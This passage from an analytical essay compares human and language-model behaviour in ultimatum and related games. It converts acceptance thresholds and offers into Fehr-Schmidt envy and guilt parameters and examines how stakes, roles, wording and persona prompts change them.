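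The Slovak proposers seem to have adjusted their expectations. Among those who began by offering at least 35%, offers fell over the ten rounds at the two higher stakes but not at the lowest. In Slonim and Roth's learning model, this happens because proposers learn that responders reject less often at those stakes. If so, the offers fell without any change in the proposers' guilt.

The offers in the Indian experiment are much lower, partly because of the instructions. Andersen and colleagues told proposers that, with a money-maximising responder, "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount to the responder". They wanted more low offers because earlier studies of rejections had too few.

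### Too few low offers

Responders accept nearly all offers close to half at any stake, so those offers reveal little about whether higher stakes change their behaviour. Slonim and Roth's fitted model shows how much depends on the size of the offer:

| Offer (% of the sum) | Predicted rejections at the lowest stake | Predicted rejections at the highest stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 25 | 78% | 33% |
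| 45 | 9% | 1.5% |

The large difference is for offers of 25%, but more than three-quarters of the offers in the experiment were at least 40%. In the first round, the lowest-stake responders received only 14 offers below half and the highest-stake responders 15. If all of those had been 45%, the model would predict about one rejection in the lowest-stake group and usually none in the highest-stake group.

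Slonim and Roth simulated 500 experiments in which higher stakes made responders reject less often. A test at the 5% level detected the effect in fewer than 5% of the simulations when it used only first-round data, but detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes in all of them when it used all ten rounds. Earlier one-round studies that reported no effect of stakes on rejections may have been too small to detect one.

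Offers can also change with the stakes, which makes acceptance rates harder to compare. When Cameron raised the sum from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah, the number of proposers offering less than 20% fell from nine to three out of 37, so acceptance rates would have risen even if every responder had kept the same threshold. After controlling for the size of the offer, Cameron estimated that responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept at 200,000 rupiah than at 5,000. This evidence was weak, because the difference was just significant in a one-sided test and a joint test of all three stakes was not significant.

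Together, the Slovak and Indian results make a stronger case that responders become less demanding as the stake rises. In the Slovak data, the predicted rejection rate for an offer of 25% falls from above one half to below it, which a reduction in errors alone can't explain. The fitted curves reach a 50% rejection rate at offers of about 32% of the sum for the lowest stake and 21% for the highest. The formula for the acceptance threshold converts these offers to alphas of 0.90 and 0.36. A stake 25 times larger therefore reduces the group's estimated envy by more than half, although the model assumes that alpha doesn't depend on the stake.

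In India, the average offer at the highest stake was 12%, and a responder who accepts 12% has an alpha of at most 0.16. Under the mix of preferences that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, 70% of responders would reject such an offer. Some people still turn down large amounts. One of Cameron's subjects rejected 41,000 rupiah, roughly what that person spent in a month.

Asking responders for their lowest acceptable offer avoids the need for low offers. Novakova and Flegr (2013) did this in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* and found that the shares people offered and the smallest shares they would accept both tended to fall as the stakes rose.

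### When the other player is a computer

The Fehr-Schmidt formula depends only on the payoffs, not on who chose them. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked people for the lowest offer they would accept, and they gave lower amounts when chance had chosen the split than when another player had. In *The neural basis of economic decision-making in the ultimatum game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues similarly reported that people rejected fewer low offers from a computer than from a person.

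The two results raise different problems for the formula. In Blount's experiment, another person received the rest of the money even when chance had chosen the split. The payoffs were the same, so a single alpha can't explain why people answered differently, and they must have cared about the intention behind the offer. A computer that keeps 8 dollars has no use for the money, so a responder who accepts the other 2 may not feel behind anyone. In that case, the gap disappears from the formula and even a very envious person would accept.

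Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally did not treat human and algorithmic opponents differently, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. This fits the idea that people feel envy only when someone else benefits. Researchers who estimate alpha from games against a computer therefore have to decide whose payoff, if anyone's, to include in the formula.

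The same question arises when the other player is also a language model. If two models divide 10 dollars, it is unclear whether either has a payoff in the ordinary sense.

### Offers from language models

The average offers given earlier from Araujo and Uhlig's experiment range from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2. Each average combines 16 prompts, which cover every combination of four sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars, two kinds of responder (a person or another AI model), and two roles for the language model (playing for itself or advising a user).

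The models had to give their explanation before the amounts. The number of usable answers suggests that several models were still given each prompt the original 100 times, instead of the 50 that Araujo and Uhlig settled on.

They then estimated how the offer changed each time the sum became ten times larger. The last two columns below follow from their estimates:

| Model | Change in offer per tenfold increase (percentage points) | Fitted offer at $10 (%) | Fitted offer at $10,000 (%) |
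|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.7 | 15 | 32 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | −5.1 | 41 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −9.3 | 57 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | 70 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.2 | 83 | 44 |

Only GPT-5 mini's offers are consistent with scale invariance. Four models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger, and Gemma 3 offered a larger share. All five estimates are statistically significant, but the standard errors assume that repeated answers to the same prompt are independent. There are only 16 prompts, so different wording could change the results by more than the standard errors suggest.

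The averages also conceal very different responses to the stakes. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression allows the effect of the sum to depend on who is playing. For DeepSeek and Gemma 3, it fits the answers closely and implies the following offers, with small negative values shown as zero:

| Who divides the money | Responder | DeepSeek, $10 → $10,000 (%) | Gemma 3, $10 → $10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
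| Model, for itself | AI model | 54 → 6 | 50 → 5 |
| Model, for itself | Person | 50 → 50 | 11 → 29 |
| User, with the model's advice | AI model | 10 → 10 | 0 → 86 |
| User, with the model's advice | Person | 49 → 46 | 0 → 7 |

DeepSeek's offers depend strongly on the stakes only when it plays for itself against another AI model. Gemma 3's offers fall as the stakes grow in that pairing and rise in the other three. When Gemma 3 advises a user facing an AI model, it recommends offering almost nothing at low stakes and most of the money at high stakes. The rules are the same throughout, and the two players' possible payoffs differ only in scale.

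DeepSeek may offer people more because it predicts that they reject low offers and that AI models accept them. Even a selfish proposer should offer people more if it predicts this. The explanation doesn't work for every model, because at a stake of 10 dollars Gemma 3 offers an AI model half and a person only 11%.

Polachek and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with ten language models, using the original instructions and adding a stake of 200,000 rupees. The average human offer had fallen at each step, from 24% of the stake to 12%. Of the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro also lowered its average offer at every step, and it started at 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9% of 20 rupees, 39% of 200 and 10% of 200,000, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 42 and 50%. A model could therefore seem more generous than people at one stake and less generous at another.

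In some prompts, Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models then offered less, whereas wealth made no significant difference to the people in the original experiment. The Fehr-Schmidt model does not explain the lower offers. Earlier wealth is irrelevant if players consider only the money in the game, and if they also count earlier wealth, the proposer is further ahead and has, if anything, more reason to give.

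### Playing for itself or advising a user

The larger Llama model, Llama 3.3, changed most when it became an adviser. With 10 dollars and an AI responder, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offered about 92% when playing for itself and 20% when advising a user. Their more detailed regression gives a wider gap, with an offer of 7% when advising.

No single beta can describe both answers. The offer of 92% fits the Fehr-Schmidt model only if the proposer doubts that the responder would accept an equal split. The answers may differ because the language model treats money as worth little to itself but valuable to a user. In the advice prompts, the "own payoff" belongs to the user, and a good adviser might want the user to earn as much as possible, whatever the adviser thinks of inequality. Parameters estimated from advice would then describe the language model's view of the user's interests.

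DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 also recommended lower offers on average as advisers than they made for themselves, but the differences were much smaller. The average difference was close to zero for Gemma 3 and Mistral, although for Gemma 3 this was because large differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

The models often recommended generosity as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral advised a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI model to maximise the chance of receiving something. DeepSeek justified an equal split as giving both players an incentive to accept. GPT-5 mini also considered acceptance but concluded that 1% was enough, because a rational responder would accept any positive amount. The recommended offers ranged from 1% to 90%, although all three explanations concerned the responder's likely reaction.

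Some explanations use game theory badly, for example by calling the game "zero-sum" even though a rejection destroys the whole amount. Araujo and Uhlig also criticise explanations that call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but these explanations are more defensible. As Cameron notes, any split that the responder accepts can be a Nash equilibrium in this game. If the responder would reject anything below 90%, offering 90% is the proposer's best reply. However, the threat to reject lower offers is not believable, since a selfish responder would accept 80%.

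In the January 2026 version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person would accept 25% or more, and that an AI model would accept the average threshold it had stated as responder. By this measure, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of the highest available payoff when playing for itself against an AI model.

GPT-5 mini, whose offers were closest to the selfish prediction, gave up about 92% when advising a user who was playing against a person. The offers it recommended were so low that the calculation treated almost all of them as rejected. The measure therefore gives similar results for proposers who offer too much and those who offer too little, so it can't show which models care about the other player. Araujo and Uhlig no longer mention these losses in the revised abstract.

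### From thresholds to alpha

Araujo and Uhlig asked responders for the lowest share they would accept, so their results are easy to convert into alphas, although the paper does not do this. The table takes the fitted average threshold at the lowest and highest stakes and applies the usual formula, alpha = s / (P − 2s):

| Model | Threshold at $10 (%) | Threshold at $10,000 (%) | Alpha at $10 | Alpha at $10,000 |
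|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 14.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.4 | 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 23.7 | 3.8 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.2 | 28.6 | 3.19 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 47.3 | 5.93 | 8.79 |

At 10 dollars, DeepSeek's alpha of 0.45 is close to the average of 0.467 that Nunnari and Pozzi found across human studies. At 10,000 dollars, its alpha is 0.04, which is nearly selfish. Testing at only one of these stakes could therefore suggest either that DeepSeek is about as envious as people or that it has almost no envy. Gemma 3 shows nearly the same decline.

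The change in Mistral's estimated alpha is probably meaningless. Mistral's threshold rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but alpha increases so steeply near an equal split that the estimate rose by almost 3.

The alphas for the two Llama models also need careful interpretation, because they average over prompts that drew very different answers. The apparent rise in Llama 3.3's alpha with the stakes comes from one of the four pairings. When the model played for itself against an AI model, its fitted threshold rose from 2% to 53%, while in the other three pairings the threshold fell from about 7% to roughly zero. No alpha corresponds to a threshold of 53%, since even the most envious responder accepts half. The average alpha of 0.20 at 10,000 dollars therefore describes none of the four pairings.

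Llama 3.2 told users to insist on exactly half, which puts no upper limit on alpha. When it played for itself against another AI model with 10 dollars at stake, the lowest share it would accept was 23%, which gives an alpha of 0.42. The value of 3.19 in the table is an average of these answers and even higher thresholds against human proposers.

DeepSeek's threshold fell more consistently as the stakes rose, doing so in all three pairings for which the regression has estimates. The pairing of a human proposer with a human user is missing. The identity of the players also mattered. At 10 dollars, the lowest offer DeepSeek would accept for itself was 27% from a person and 19% from an AI model, and it recommended that a user accept as little as 13% from an AI model. These thresholds give alphas of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.18. The higher threshold for human proposers is consistent with findings in people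 by Blount and by Sanfey and colleagues.

The effect of the stakes also looks similar to the effect in people. DeepSeek's threshold fell by 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, and Gemma 3's fell by 5.8. The thresholds from Slonim and Roth's curves fell by about 8 points, though the people in that experiment were dividing real money.

### Hypothetical money and large numbers

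A person playing for real money loses 2,000 dollars by rejecting 20% of 10,000 dollars. A language model in these experiments loses nothing by rejecting any offer, so if its threshold falls at higher stakes, the cause must be something other than a larger loss. The model may have learned from its training text that people accept smaller shares of larger sums, or that turning down thousands of dollars is foolish.

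The fairest human comparison is with people who also play for hypothetical money. Cameron ran one such session, in which 40 pairs imagined dividing 5,000 rupiah and then 200,000. Their offers did not differ significantly from those in the real game. But responders accepted only 47% of the offers in the first round and 55% in the second, compared with 79% and 90% when other students played for the same sums in real money. Responders in the first hypothetical round were 26 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer. Rejecting an unfair offer is easier when it costs nothing, so hypothetical games can make people seem more envious than they are when real money is at stake.

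The fortyfold increase in the imaginary sum had no significant effect on Cameron's responders. In an earlier experiment by Straub and Murnighan, which Slonim and Roth describe, the average lowest acceptable offer stayed near 20% for sums from 10 to 100 dollars, which subjects had a chance of receiving. It fell below 20% for a hypothetical 1,000 or 1 million dollars. The size of imaginary stakes thus sometimes affects people's responses, but the evidence is too thin to say how much DeepSeek's decline differs from theirs.

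A language model might also react to the number itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The players received penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, depending on who cooperated. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They ran 10,000 games with five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano.

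Changing the scale substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often increasing cooperation in some models and reducing it in others. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after "You are cooperative".

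The prisoner's dilemma isn't an ultimatum game, and the prompts described a criminal interrogation instead of a division of money. Still, scale invariance is predicted in both games, and a model's need for money can't explain these violations. However, Cook and colleagues found no effect of scale when they varied the sum in their dictator game with a language model.

An ultimatum experiment could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the stake by describing the same sum as 10 dollars in one prompt and 1,000 cents in another. If a responder's threshold fell from 24% in the first prompt to 17% in the second, its estimated alpha would fall from 0.46 to 0.26 even though the amount of money was the same.

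## Consistency between proposer and responder

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, each player has one alpha and one beta, which stay the same when the player changes roles. If a language model has stable preferences of this kind, a single pair of values should explain both what it offers and what it accepts, given how it expects the other player to act.

With only one ultimatum game, this test is almost impossible to fail, because the two roles depend on different parameters. A player who offers half and accepts a tenth passes the test, and so does one who offers a tenth and rejects anything below 40%. The test becomes stricter if players also state their beliefs, decide about several splits, or play other games that depend on the same parameters.

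### Three kinds of role reversal

In some experiments, people play both roles in turn, so experience in one role can affect behaviour in the other. A proposer whose offer has just been rejected may offer more next time, or become more willing to reject offers as a responder. Blanco and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding all results until the end.

In other experiments, players make both decisions before they know their role, and chance then determines which decision counts. This may change what they consider fair. A player might not mind an 80/20 split if both players had the same chance of getting the 80. The Fehr-Schmidt formula compares only final payoffs, so this attitude would show up in a fit as a low alpha or a low beta.

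With a language model, researchers can also keep the description of the game and change only which role the model plays. Each answer comes from a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust one answer to match the other. But the two prompts usually differ in more than the role. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, for example, only the responder worked out the payoffs before deciding.

### Offers, thresholds and beliefs in people

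In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, people with higher acceptance thresholds also made higher offers, even though alpha and beta were uncorrelated.

Their suggested explanation is projection, in which people use their own threshold to predict the other player's. Suppose two proposers feel no guilt (each has a beta of zero) and assume that responders are as envious as they are. The one with an alpha of 0.5 expects responders to insist on 25% of the sum and offers 25%. The one with an alpha of 2 offers 40%. Their offers rise with their thresholds, so a researcher who assumed that both had the same beliefs would wrongly conclude that the second has the higher beta.

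To check for projection, researchers need to know what players expect. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the preferences of 112 people, who made decisions for both roles before learning which they had, and also guessed what the others would do. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer an equal split of 50 points each or one particular unequal split. If the responder rejected the unequal split, both players received 10 points.

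Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave the same games to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their results allow a direct comparison:

| Unequal split (proposer/responder) | People: offered equal split | People: accepted unequal | People: expected acceptance | GPT-4o: offered equal split | GPT-4o: accepted unequal | GPT-4o: expected acceptance |
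|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 49% | 96% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 65/35 | 52% | 96% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 71% |
| 70/30 | 46% | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 75/25 | 43% | 90% | 83% | 94% | 100% | 66% |
| 80/20 | 60% | 88% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 61% |
| 85/15 | 60% | 81% | 72% | 92% | 54% | 36% |

People's expectations were close to their own behaviour. They accepted 91% of the unequal splits on average and expected others to accept 83%. This fits projection, but it would also happen if people predicted each other well, because they were trying to guess the group's average behaviour. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether people who rejected more also expected more rejections from others.

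GPT-4o accepted 92% of the unequal splits but expected others to accept only 63%, so it did not assume that others would act as it did. It also did not predict people's responses accurately.

### What GPT-4o's offers say about guilt

With the 80/20 split, a selfish proposer gets 80 points if the responder accepts and 10 otherwise, compared with a certain 50 from the equal split. The unequal offer is better on average if the chance of acceptance exceeds 40/70, or 57%. Guilt raises this figure. The table gives the corresponding limits for all six games, using the average beliefs above:

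| Unequal split | Chance of acceptance at which a selfish proposer is indifferent | Lowest beta for an equal offer, with people's beliefs | Lowest beta for an equal offer, with GPT-4o's beliefs | Alpha above which a responder rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 80% | 0.30 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 65/35 | 73% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 70/30 | 67% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 75/25 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
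| 80/20 | 57% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 85/15 | 53% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o offered an equal split almost every time, while only roughly half of people did, but its offers are weaker evidence of guilt. People expected the unequal split to be accepted often enough that a selfish proposer would have offered it every time, so those who offered an equal split gave some evidence of guilt, or at least of caution. GPT-4o was so pessimistic about acceptance that a beta of 0.09 is enough to explain all six of its results. In three of the games, even a selfish proposer with its beliefs would have offered an equal split.

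Lu and colleagues nevertheless estimated a beta of 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.24 for people, because they fitted one set of parameters to three games. Besides the ultimatum game, GPT-4o played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either splits a larger total equally or keeps most of it. Each game had six versions with different payoffs, and they ran each of the 18 versions 50 times, using a new conversation each time.

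In both of the other games, a second mover whose partner has cooperated chooses between an equal outcome and one that gives it much more than its partner, who cannot reject the choice. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the options were 45 points each, or 90 for the second mover and 10 for its partner. Preferring the equal outcome requires a beta above 45/80, or 0.56. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome 90% of the time, and people chose it 15% of the time. These decisions require a high beta, whereas the ultimatum offers are only consistent with one.

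### Two published versions of the estimates

Lu and colleagues used van Leeuwen and Alger's method, which adds a Kantian concern and random error to the Fehr-Schmidt model. A January 2026 draft, *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, gives the same estimates as the later version. But Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, an essay by three of the paper's four authors, report different values for what they describe as the same experiment:

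| Parameter | GPT-4o, paper | GPT-4o, essay | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (envy) | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Beta (guilt) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Kantian concern | 0.05 | Indistinguishable from zero | 0.10 |

The two values for beta lead to similar conclusions, but those for alpha do not. In the paper, GPT-4o has less than a quarter of the envy that people have, while in the essay its envy is close to the human level. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

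The published choices fit an alpha of 0.035 better than one of 0.18. With an alpha of 0.18, accepting 20 points when the proposer gets 80 has a utility of 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, which is less than the 10 from rejecting. But GPT-4o accepted this split 96% of the time. With an alpha of 0.035, accepting has a utility of 17.9, which is consistent with that rate.

The paper's standard errors are small, at 0.005 for alpha and 0.014 for beta. They measure how much the estimates would vary if the same prompts were run again, but do not test whether the formula is right. Lu and colleagues describe the parameters as a compact summary of behaviour rather than a recovery of the model's true preferences.

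### Payoffs and beliefs

Lu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o responded little to changes in the payoffs. Human second movers in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated between 15% of the time, when cooperating cost them a lot, and 50%, when it cost them little. GPT-4o's cooperation rate stayed between 90% and 100%.

This could mean that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who cooperates. But a player with a beta of 0.61 would also cooperate in every version, because none requires a beta above 0.56. GPT-4o's few refusals to cooperate also fit the inequity aversion model. As a second mover facing a cooperative partner, it refused 10 to 14% of the time in the three versions that require a beta of 0.5 or more, and at most 2% of the time in the other nine. A choice between 30 points each and 90 for GPT-4o with 10 for its partner would distinguish the two explanations. Cooperating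 would then require a beta of 0.75, so a player with a beta of 0.61 would stop cooperating, while one following the fixed rule would continue.

The mismatch between GPT-4o's actions and its stated beliefs is not by itself a contradiction, because the Fehr-Schmidt model does not require players to think that others are like them. A choice is inconsistent only if it is a poor response to the player's own beliefs, given its alpha and beta.

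A more specific problem is that GPT-4o's beliefs about others are a muted projection of its own behavior. When it would almost always take an action itself, it usually predicted that around two thirds of others would. When it would almost never take the action, it predicted about a third. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it cooperated with cooperators 98% of the time and expected 67% of others to do so. It cooperated with defectors 2% of the time and expected 33% of others to do so.

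The order of the answers may contribute, because GPT-4o had to give its decisions before its guesses, in a single line of at most 20 characters, with no room for reasoning. If it fitted its guesses to its decisions, the low values of beta in the table above are also less certain.

### Other models, stakes and instructions

Two small OpenAI models that reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved very differently from GPT-4o. They offered the equal split 2% and 1% of the time, accepted every unequal split and expected others to accept about 95% of them. They also almost never cooperated in the other two games. An alpha and a beta close to zero explain all of these choices, so both models easily pass the consistency test. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' statement that other frontier models in the paper showed patterns similar to GPT-4o's.

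The prompt complicates the comparison because it included an instruction to make the decisions the models thought would "maximize your points". The selfish choices of o3-mini and o4-mini may be due to this instruction, which GPT-4o did not follow when it took 45 points instead of 90.

To test the effect of the stakes, Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from 50 cents to 50 dollars and then to 5,000 dollars. GPT-4o's share of equal offers was 96%, 98% and 94%, and its acceptance rate was 92%, 96% and 94%. These changes are much smaller than most of those Araujo and Uhlig found when they changed the sum itself. Lu and colleagues kept the payoffs in the prompt between 10 and 90 points. This suggests that the size of the numbers matters more than the money they represent, although the two studies used different models.

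The check on wording was less reassuring. Lu and colleagues compared the original instructions for human players with the version they had rewritten for a language model. The ultimatum results barely changed, but in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's rate of cooperation with a player who had already defected was 95% under the original instructions and 2% under the revised ones.

In one version of that game, cooperating with a defector meant taking 10 points and giving the other player 90, when both could have had 30. Only a player who likes being far behind, with an alpha below −0.25, would do this. Yet under the same instructions GPT-4o rejected the 85/15 split nearly half the time, which implies an alpha of about 0.07. No single alpha fits both choices, so GPT-4o either misread the original instructions or fails the test under them.

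### Making GPT-4o selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues then tried to change GPT-4o's preferences in two ways. They first added instructions to the prompt. In one version, they told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, and in another, to also consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player acted the same way.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on new examples. One copy learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with the choices of a purely selfish player, and another from 400 with the choices of a player who gives equal weight to self-interest and Kantian concern. Neither copy saw an ultimatum game during this training. The results in that game were:

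| Version of GPT-4o | Equal offers | Accepted 70/30 | Accepted 75/25 | Accepted 85/15 | Accepted overall | Estimated alpha | Estimated beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 92% | 0.035 | 0.61 |
| Told to be selfish | 85% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 95% | – | – |
| Told to be moral | 100% | 88% | 20% | 0% | 52% | – | – |
| Trained to be selfish | 100% | 96% | 24% | 0% | 56% | −0.03 | 0.22 |
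| Trained to be Kantian | 100% | 66% | 60% | 2% | 49% | −0.01 | 0.44 |

The moral instruction mainly affected the responder. GPT-4o's share of equal offers rose by only 4 percentage points, though it had little room to rise, while its acceptance rate fell from 92% to 52%. With the instruction, GPT-4o accepted most 70/30 splits and rejected most 75/25 splits, which implies an alpha between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with about 0.07 without it. A few sentences about good outcomes made GPT-4o behave as if it were several times more envious, even though every rejection left both players with less.

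The instruction also lowered the share of others that GPT-4o expected to accept the 75/25 split, from 66% to 39%, which again resembles projection. With these new beliefs, a completely selfish proposer would offer the equal split in all six games, so GPT-4o's ultimatum offers after the instruction to be moral provide no evidence of guilt.

A selfish responder should accept all six unequal splits, since even 15 points is more than 10, and so should the Kantian player that Lu and colleagues used for training. But the copies of the model trained to be selfish and Kantian both rejected far more offers than the original did. The selfish copy began rejecting somewhere between the 70/30 and 75/25 splits, so its envy parameter, alpha, should be at least 0.25, even after allowing for the Kantian concern in the fit. The published estimate is −0.03, which is lower than the original model's even though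 the rejection rate rose from 8% to 44%.

The new estimates of beta are closer to zero, the value used to train both copies, and Lu and colleagues interpret the changes as broadly successful. But the selfish copy rejected every 85/15 split, which a reader who saw only the table of estimates would not expect. A single fit to three games can produce this mismatch, because the parameters that best describe all of the choices together may describe one role in one game badly.

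The responder's behaviour also changed easily. When Lu and colleagues left out cues about the model's identity, the Kantian copy accepted 86% of unequal splits instead of 49%, though it still always proposed an equal split.

### Selfish personalities

Ferraz and colleagues found what looks like the opposite asymmetry in 17 open-weight models. They gave the models personalities based on the Dark Factor, a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. The level 1 prompt described someone who puts fairness before personal gain, and the level 5 prompt described someone who is ruthless and may enjoy the suffering of others.

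The proposer divided 40 euros by choosing either 20 each or 32 for itself and 8 for the responder. In separate conversations, a responder with one of the same personalities decided whether to accept the 32/8 split. Averaged over all the models, the results were:

| Level of selfishness | Fair offers | Unfair splits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

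Proposers became much more selfish, while the acceptance rate rose and then fell, averaging 80%. At higher levels, both proposers and responders mentioned fairness less and personal gain more in their written justifications. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts change what responders write but not how they choose.

However, the average understates how much responders reacted to the prompt, because many did react but not all in the same direction. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer at every level of selfishness, while in others acceptance rose or fell sharply with the level. Personality explained only 4% of the variation in responders' decisions, but differences in how the models reacted to it explained another 26%.

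The personality descriptions may also have given responders conflicting reasons. A kind responder might accept the 8 euros because it also wants the proposer to have the 32, or reject them to defend fairness. A ruthless one might accept for the money or reject because it enjoys hurting the proposer. The last motive could explain why acceptance fell at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training makes models resist extremely selfish roles.

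When Ferraz and colleagues wrote more explicit descriptions, responders followed them. The ruthless version now stated that taking 8 euros is better than taking nothing, and the fair version described someone who feels compelled to punish greed. In the five models that received these prompts, the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. But these descriptions come close to telling the model which option to choose.

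Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, reacted even more abruptly. They always made fair offers at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer, while GPT-4.1's decisions switched back and forth from one level to the next.

It is difficult to say whether people show the same asymmetry. Ferraz and colleagues compared the models with more than 4,000 people who had taken a Dark Factor test. In their regression, people who were more selfish accepted fewer unfair splits, but the paper's introduction describes the same human results as showing greater acceptance.

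### When an instruction changes one role

A change in behavior in only one role does not contradict the Fehr-Schmidt model. The original personality descriptions are mostly about how a player treats others (beta), with little about how it feels to be treated badly (alpha). If a prompt lowers beta and leaves alpha unchanged, offers should fall and acceptance should stay the same.

The experiment can't show that this is what happened, because each role had only two options. A responder accepts 8 euros out of 40 if its alpha is below 0.33, so alpha could rise from 0 to 0.3 without changing any decision. A proposer who is certain of acceptance makes the fair offer if its beta is above 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.29 if the proposer expects acceptance 80% of the time, and below 62.5% it makes the fair offer even with a beta of zero. Ferraz and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected,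 so the fall in fair offers could reflect less guilt, more confidence that responders would accept, or both.

Responders can also change more than proposers. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gave language models personas based on the behaviour of individual people. This brought play in the ultimatum game closer to human behaviour, particularly among responders. Together with the result of the moral instruction to GPT-4o, this makes it unlikely that responders' choices are generally harder to influence than proposers'.

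An estimate of alpha or beta therefore describes a language model together with its prompt. The same 17 models would appear to have a high average beta at level 1 and a low one at level 5, and neither value is obviously the models' own. People can also act out a role when asked, but an experimenter can usually assume they have their own preferences to return to afterwards. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its behavior under a prompt without a personality, but GPT-4o's cooperation with defectors shows that even this can depend on how the instructions describe the game.

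## Changes of wording

Alpha and beta apply only to payoffs, so the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that a player will make the same choices however an experimenter describes the game. People and language models both choose differently when the description changes. Whether this is evidence against an estimate of alpha or beta depends on what the new wording changed.

Writing "10 US dollars" instead of "$10" gives a responder no good reason to change its acceptance threshold. If the threshold moves anyway, the estimated alpha partly reflects the wording of the prompt. But a responder with firm views about fairness might accept less when told that the proposer earned the money, because many people think that those who earn money deserve more of it.

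Take a responder with an alpha of 0.5, who normally rejects anything below 2.50 dollars out of 10. Suppose this responder thinks that a proposer who earned the role deserves 1.5 times as much as they do. They now feel behind only to the extent that the proposer gets more than that, so accepting an offer of s dollars has a utility of

s − 0.5 × [(10 − s) − 1.5 × s] = 2.25 × s − 5

The threshold falls to $2.22, which the usual formula converts to an alpha of 0.40. The responder dislikes unfairness as much as before, but the estimate is a fifth lower because the formula still treats an equal split as the fair one.

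### Earned roles, sales and claims

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) tested earned roles in ultimatum and dictator experiments. People won the right to move first by scoring high on a general knowledge quiz, and the instructions reinforced the idea that they had earned it. These first movers behaved significantly more selfishly. A lower offer in an ultimatum game could mean that the proposer expects responders to respect an earned role. In a dictator game the recipient can't reject the gift, so a lower gift suggests a different view of what is fair.

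Most experiments give the proposer or divider money they did not earn. *Windfalls versus earnings* questions how much such games reveal about ordinary decisions, since people usually earn what they share. Prompts for language models typically describe a windfall too.

Describing the game as a sale can also change what seems fair. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to them and 10 dollars to a buyer. At a price of 8 dollars, the seller gains 8 and the buyer gains 2. If the buyer refuses, neither gains anything. These are the same payoffs as in an 8/2 offer, but customers don't normally expect a shop to give them half of the gain from a sale.

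Players can also claim money instead of offering it. Suppose two people claim dollars in turn from a pool of 10, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10. If the first claims 8, the second can claim the remaining 2, or claim more and leave both with nothing, much like a responder who is offered 2 dollars. *The claiming effect* (Larrick and Blount, 1997) examined why people are more generous in social dilemmas than in ultimatum games.

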